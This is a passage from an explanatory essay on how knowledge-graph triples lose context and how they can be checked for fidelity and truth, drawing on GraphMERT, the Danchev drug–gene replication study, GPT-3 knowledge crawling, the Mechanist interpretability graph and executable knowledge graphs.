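The sentence had already left out some details, such as that the researchers kept every MLP layer in place. The triple leaves out more. "Performs" could describe a circuit that keeps 87% of the logit difference or one that keeps 40%, so no particular experimental result would refute the triple. A second triple, (26-head circuit, part of, GPT-2 small), would restore the model's name, and some knowledge graphs allow extra fields for conditions and numbers, but the designer has to decide in advance that those fields matter.

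Merging names can also turn two true claims into a false one. For example, Negative Name Movers work against the right answer in GPT-2 small but help in Pythia. If the system merges the two groups of heads into one entity, the graph will either contradict itself or apply each finding to both models.

A reader can recover the missing details if the triple links to its source. In Chen, Jiang and colleagues' graphs, each triple from the first pass includes the document and section it came from. The system then splits compound entities and adds broader concepts, such as "infant media exposure" for a phrase about babies watching television. It labels these later triples only "split" or "abstract", so a reader has to trace them back through the earlier ones.

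### Does the source support it, and is it true?

A triple can be faulty because its source doesn't support it, or because the source supports it but is mistaken. GraphMERT is a useful example because Belova and colleagues scored their triples both with and without drawing on general knowledge.

Belova and colleagues trained GraphMERT, a small language model with 80 million parameters, on medical papers about diabetes and on triples from UMLS, a large medical reference vocabulary. Given a passage, an entity and a relation, GraphMERT predicts words for the missing object, and a larger language model assembles them into a phrase. The software then removes objects that the larger model made up, triples that differ too much from the passage, and duplicates. This filtering reduced about 1.76 million candidates to 109,293 triples. Because GraphMERT learns from the whole collection of papers, it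 can propose an object that the passage doesn't mention.

Belova and colleagues had a judge model accept or reject each triple under two sets of instructions. Under the first, it was to consider only the passage. Under the second, it could also accept triples that were "factual and general truth", even if the passage did not fully support them. The researchers repeated this for a graph that a much larger model, Qwen3-32B, had extracted from the same text.

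| Graph | Judge | Context only | Context plus general truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphMERT | Qwen3-32B | 69.8% | 72.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | 40.2% | 48.1% |
| GraphMERT | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 49.1% | 44.3% |

GraphMERT does better throughout. Missing verdicts from Gemini explain the last row, which looks wrong because the second instructions only add a reason to accept a triple. Gemini failed to answer yes or no for 9.2% of the Qwen triples under the first instructions and 25.4% under the second. Among the triples that did get a verdict, the acceptance rate rose from 54% to 59%.

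Both column headings are imprecise. Even under the first instructions, the judge had to reject triples that added no useful medical information, including those the passage plainly stated. The judge model assessed "general truth" using what it had learned in training, which may include mistakes repeated in medical texts.

Belova and colleagues designed an example to mislead language models, and it shows how the two questions can have different answers. They wrote a passage that describes chronic kidney disease as a renal disorder but also mentions findings in the grey matter of the cerebellum, part of the brain. They then asked four large models to complete the triple (chronic kidney disease, has finding site, ...). Only one gave the UMLS answer, the kidney. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "cerebellar gray matter" and quoted the passage in support. Belova and colleagues count this as an error, which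 it is for a medical database. But the answer follows the passage's wording quite closely, so it might pass a check against the passage alone, and even a check against UMLS only compares one text with another.

Repeating the extraction can show that the extractor is unstable, but not that the source is wrong. For example, a system could correctly extract the "previous-token head" label in Pythia-160M a thousand times without revealing that the label is doubtful, which Haklay and colleagues found by running the model.

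Triples with the relation "causes" need extra care because they can look like experimental results. Hassanzadeh (2024), in *WikiCausal*, provides a way to evaluate causal links that software extracts from about 65,000 Wikipedia articles. He estimates how many links the software missed by counting how many of the causal links in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, the software found. He estimates how many of the extracted links are correct by asking a language model whether the cause "could" result in the effect. He expects language models to do this well because they were probably trained on Wikipedia and Wikidata. That training makes them convenient for checking whether a link is plausible, but it also means their agreement is not independent evidence. Neither the extraction nor the evaluation involves changing the cause and observing what happens to the effect.

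### Testing thousands of published claims

Claims from text can still be falsified by experiment. The largest such test comes from biomedicine. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) compared 51,292 published claims about drugs and genes, from 3,363 articles, with the results of LINCS L1000, a programme in which robots applied thousands of compounds to human cells and measured the effects on genes. The claims came from a database in which curators record each one as a triple, such as (benzo(a)pyrene, decreases expression of, SLC22A3), where expression means how active the gene is.

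For each drug and gene, L1000 had results from many combinations of cell type, dose and duration. Each result was a z-score, which is positive if the drug made the gene more active, negative if it made it less active, and larger for clearer effects. Danchev and colleagues combined the $k$ scores for a pair into one:

$$Z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_i$$

A claim counted as replicated if $Z$ had the predicted sign. This is an easy test because it ignores effect size, which the database did not record, and a random guess passes about half the time. Overall, 55.6% of claims replicated, compared with a chance rate of 50.3%, which the researchers estimated by shuffling the L1000 results among the claims.

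This result is weak partly because most effects depended on the conditions. Only 41% of the drug–gene pairs showed a consistent effect across the L1000 experiments. Among these, 60.4% of the claims replicated, while the rate for the rest was barely above chance. The triple omits the cell type and dose, so a failed match does not show that the original experiment was wrong. The drug may have had that effect in the cells the researchers used. The IOI triple has the same weakness because it omits the ablation method and the metric.

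Danchev and colleagues used only the consistent pairs for the rest of their analysis and grouped the claims by how strongly the literature supported them.

| Support in the literature | Average number of supporting papers | Increase in replication over chance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 6.9 | 45.5% (21.8% to 74.2%) |
| High | 3.3 | 34.5% (20.2% to 50.3%) |
| Moderate | About 2 | 16.2% (9.8% to 22.9%) |
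| Low, mostly a single paper | About 1 | 19.0% (16.9% to 21.2%) |

About 60% of single-paper claims replicated, compared with about 50% by chance. The 19.0% figure is the relative increase over chance, not the share that replicated. A second supporting paper made no clear difference, but claims with three or more supporting papers replicated much more often.

The number of papers was not all that mattered. For 2,493 claims with several published findings, the researchers also measured how independent the papers were. They calculated the Jaccard overlap between the authors of every pair of papers on a claim, then subtracted the average overlap from 1. With $n$ papers and $A_i$ as the set of authors of paper $i$, this is

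$$\text{independence} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} J(A_i, A_j)}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Suppose there are three papers on a claim, two of them have an author overlap of 0.5, and the third shares no authors with either. The independence score is 1 − 0.5/3, or 0.83. Danchev and colleagues calculated the same score for the papers' methods and for the earlier work they cited. They also measured centralisation, which is high when a few people are authors on most of the papers about a claim.

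| Predictor, tested on its own | Odds ratio for replication (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Support in the literature | 23.2 (9.1 to 59.3) |
| Independent authors | 6.3 (4.1 to 9.8) |
| Independent methods | 6.3 (3.4 to 11.5) |
| Independent earlier work | 5.5 (2.6 to 11.8) |
| Centralisation | 0.36 (0.27 to 0.48) |

Each odds ratio compares the highest value in the data with the lowest, and a ratio above 1 means that claims with higher values replicated more often. When the researchers put all the factors in one model, support and centralisation accounted for most of the effect of the others. A claim with many supporting papers from one centralised group was predicted to replicate about as often as a claim from a single paper.

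Pairs of papers that shared authors also agreed more often (98.9%) than pairs with no authors in common (88.9%). The extra agreement could come from shared methods, reluctance to publish results that contradict earlier ones, or the same people studying the same cells. The study is observational, so it can't show that spreading the work among more teams would make findings more reliable. Danchev and colleagues also acknowledge that L1000 contains errors, but its robotic measurements did not depend on what earlier papers had reported.

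*Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* describes a more direct approach than L1000, which was not designed to test these particular claims. The researchers used software to extract statements about drugs and gene expression from 12,260 papers on breast cancer. Two teams then tested statements with Eve, a laboratory robot, using different protocols and two types of cancer cell. This design can show whether a statement holds only under one protocol or in one type of cell.

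Robots have also tested claims that began as formal statements. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, an earlier robot that studied yeast genes. Adam stored background knowledge and competing hypotheses in logic, then chose and ran experiments to distinguish between the hypotheses. A claim stored in symbols can therefore be tested if it is detailed enough to predict a result.

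### What agreement means for each kind of claim

The two kinds of claim differ in what they describe and in what it takes to check them.

| | Mechanistic claim | Triple extracted from text |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Parts of a trained network | Usually something outside the text, as an author described it |
| Test | Change the network and compare the effect with a prediction | Read the source to check fidelity; observe or experiment to check truth |
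| Cost of repetition | Low for a small open model; outsiders can't repeat it if the weights are private | Low for extraction; often high for a test of truth |
| Typical error | The intervention works through a route the network doesn't normally use | A reversed relation, a missing condition, a wrong merge or a mistaken source |
| Misleading agreement | Several interventions share a faulty assumption | Several papers share a source, authors or methods |

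Belova and colleagues give examples of typical extraction errors. Qwen3-32B produced (diabetes, has finding site, urban area), although "site" in UMLS means a part of the body, and (diabetes, has method, mammography), apparently because both terms appeared in the same abstract. GraphMERT produced a triple in which diabetes causes tuberculosis, although a bacterium causes tuberculosis and diabetes only raises the risk. A medical expert can spot these errors by reading the triple. A wrong mechanistic claim is often harder to spot, because nobody knows in advance what a given attention head should do.

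Counting confirmations can mislead in both cases. If ten review articles cite one experiment, a knowledge graph may list ten sources for a claim that rests on one piece of evidence. A careful builder would trace each mention back to an experiment and count the experiments.

For mechanistic claims, the shared element is more often a method. In the group-multiplication dispute, repeating Stander's interventions in a hundred more networks would have added confirmations without ruling out the account that Wu's team later proposed. Independence scores like those Danchev and colleagues used could track this overlap. Two patching studies with the same kind of corrupted prompt and the same metric would count as partly overlapping, while a study that retrained the network would count as more independent.

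### Graphs of what a model says

Some knowledge graphs are built from a language model's answers instead of from documents. They are easy to confuse with interpretability findings because both are meant to show what a model has learned. Cohen, Geva and colleagues (2023) built such graphs from GPT-3's answers in *Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*.

They started with an entity such as Alan Turing and asked the model for relevant relations, like "educated at" and "place of birth". They then asked for the object of each relation and repeated the process with the new entities. To reduce errors, they included examples in the prompt where the right response was "Don't know". They also asked for each relation in several wordings and kept an object only if at least two wordings produced it. Depending on the setting, 82% to 92% of the resulting facts were correct according to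 manual and automated web searches.

That figure measures how often GPT-3's statements were true. In a footnote, Cohen and colleagues define a model's belief as a statement the model makes, and knowledge as a belief that is true. By this definition, a false triple can still accurately record the model's beliefs. If GPT-3 consistently gives the wrong birthplace for someone, the graph should contain that birthplace.

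A graph of answers also doesn't show how the model produced them. Suppose the graph contains (Dallas, located in, Texas) and (Texas, capital, Austin). When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model might use both facts, or it might have memorised a direct link from the question to "Austin". The graph would be the same either way, so researchers would have to intervene on the Texas step to distinguish the two.

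Repeating the questions tests whether the graph is a stable record of the model's answers. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports such tests on graphs about history, entertainment and finance. Repeated runs produced similar numbers of triples, but the wording differed a lot and the meaning differed somewhat. The difference in meaning is more serious, because a comparison of exact wording would count "educated at" and "studied at" as a disagreement. Changing the starting entity or the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are, had little effect on the graphs. Changing the language of the questions or the model had a larger effect. Combining several runs made the result more stable, but it would not remove an error that the model makes every time.

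### A knowledge graph of interpretability research

Mechanist, the AI system that attempted to test claims from 16 papers, includes a knowledge graph of the interpretability literature. Wang, Fang and colleagues collected about 13,000 papers and research blog posts for it. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, labelled each one with the part of a model studied, the setting and the method. It also recorded findings and limitations stated explicitly in the text, and left a field empty when the text was unclear.

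Three people then checked 100 randomly chosen records and found an overall accuracy of "90%+". This figure measures whether the records describe the papers correctly, not whether the papers' findings are true. For example, the graph could describe all three papers on group multiplication perfectly even though the first two gave incomplete accounts.

The sample is also fairly small. If exactly 90 of the 100 records were correct, the 95% interval would run from about 83% to 94%, so between roughly 800 and 2,200 of the 13,000 records could contain errors. The team used the errors it found to improve the extraction and reprocessed the affected records, so the current graph may have fewer errors than this estimate.

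The main purpose of the graph is to help Mechanist generate hypotheses. To test this, Wang, Fang and colleagues had the system generate hypotheses with and without the graph, converted each one into a vector that represents its meaning, and measured how widely the vectors were spread. The graph increased the spread, which is evidence that it helps the system produce a wider range of ideas, but not that more of those ideas are correct.

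Claims that agree in the graph may not be independent evidence. The blog posts come mainly from two companies, Anthropic and Goodfire, so several posts that support the same claim may come from one research group. Mechanist also adds its own validated discoveries to the graph, where they can inform later hypotheses. If one of those discoveries is wrong, a later run could start from it and seem to confirm it. Labelling the system's own findings separately would let users exclude them when counting independent evidence. The platform that Lan and colleagues propose would go further by recording which test each claim depends on.

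### Attaching code to claims

Linking each claim to code could also let a graph keep the details that a triple loses. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) introduces executable knowledge graphs, whose entries are papers, the techniques they use, and code that carries out each technique. To build one, a language model lists the techniques in a paper, finds relevant code in the paper's repository, rewrites it as a small program with its own test, and debugs the program until it runs. The system drops any technique it can't find code for.

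The researchers built a graph from 42 papers and gave it to AI agents that had to write code to replicate five other papers. The graph's code came from related work, excluding repositories that the benchmark prohibits. Another language model graded the agents' code against a detailed rubric. The table shows the results for two of the three agents, each with two underlying models. The last column leaves out one paper, MU-DPO, a mechanistic study of how training makes a model's output less toxic.

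| Agent and model | Score without graph | Score with graph | Gain in points | Gain without MU-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IterativeAgent, o3-mini | 24.6% | 31.9% | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| IterativeAgent, DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0% | 35.2% | 8.2 | 2.4 |
| PaperCoder, o3-mini | 42.3% | 53.2% | 10.9 | 7.8 |
| PaperCoder, DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 60.3% | 8.1 | 8.6 |

The average gains are fairly large, but for IterativeAgent most of the improvement came from that one paper. The graph lowered the score on some papers, by as much as 4.9 points. Each score is the best of three attempts, so it doesn't show what a single attempt would typically achieve. The gains are evidence that the graph helps agents write code that looks right to a grader, not that the replicated findings are true.

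The code seems to have been the most useful part. Removing it from the graph lowered PaperCoder's score with o3-mini by 4.6 points, compared with 2.1 for the paper entries and 1.1 for the descriptions of techniques. But agents did poorly with programs that a language model had tidied up and nobody had checked for relevance, because some looked suitable but did something else.

For the IOI claim, attached code could specify the model, prompts, ablation method and metric, and running it would give a number to compare with 87%. A reader could then see what result would count against the claim. Someone would still need to check that the code matches the claim. When people examined the executable graph, every program ran, but only 74.5% exactly matched the technique they were attached to. A program in a graph of mechanistic claims could also run without errors but patch the wrong head.
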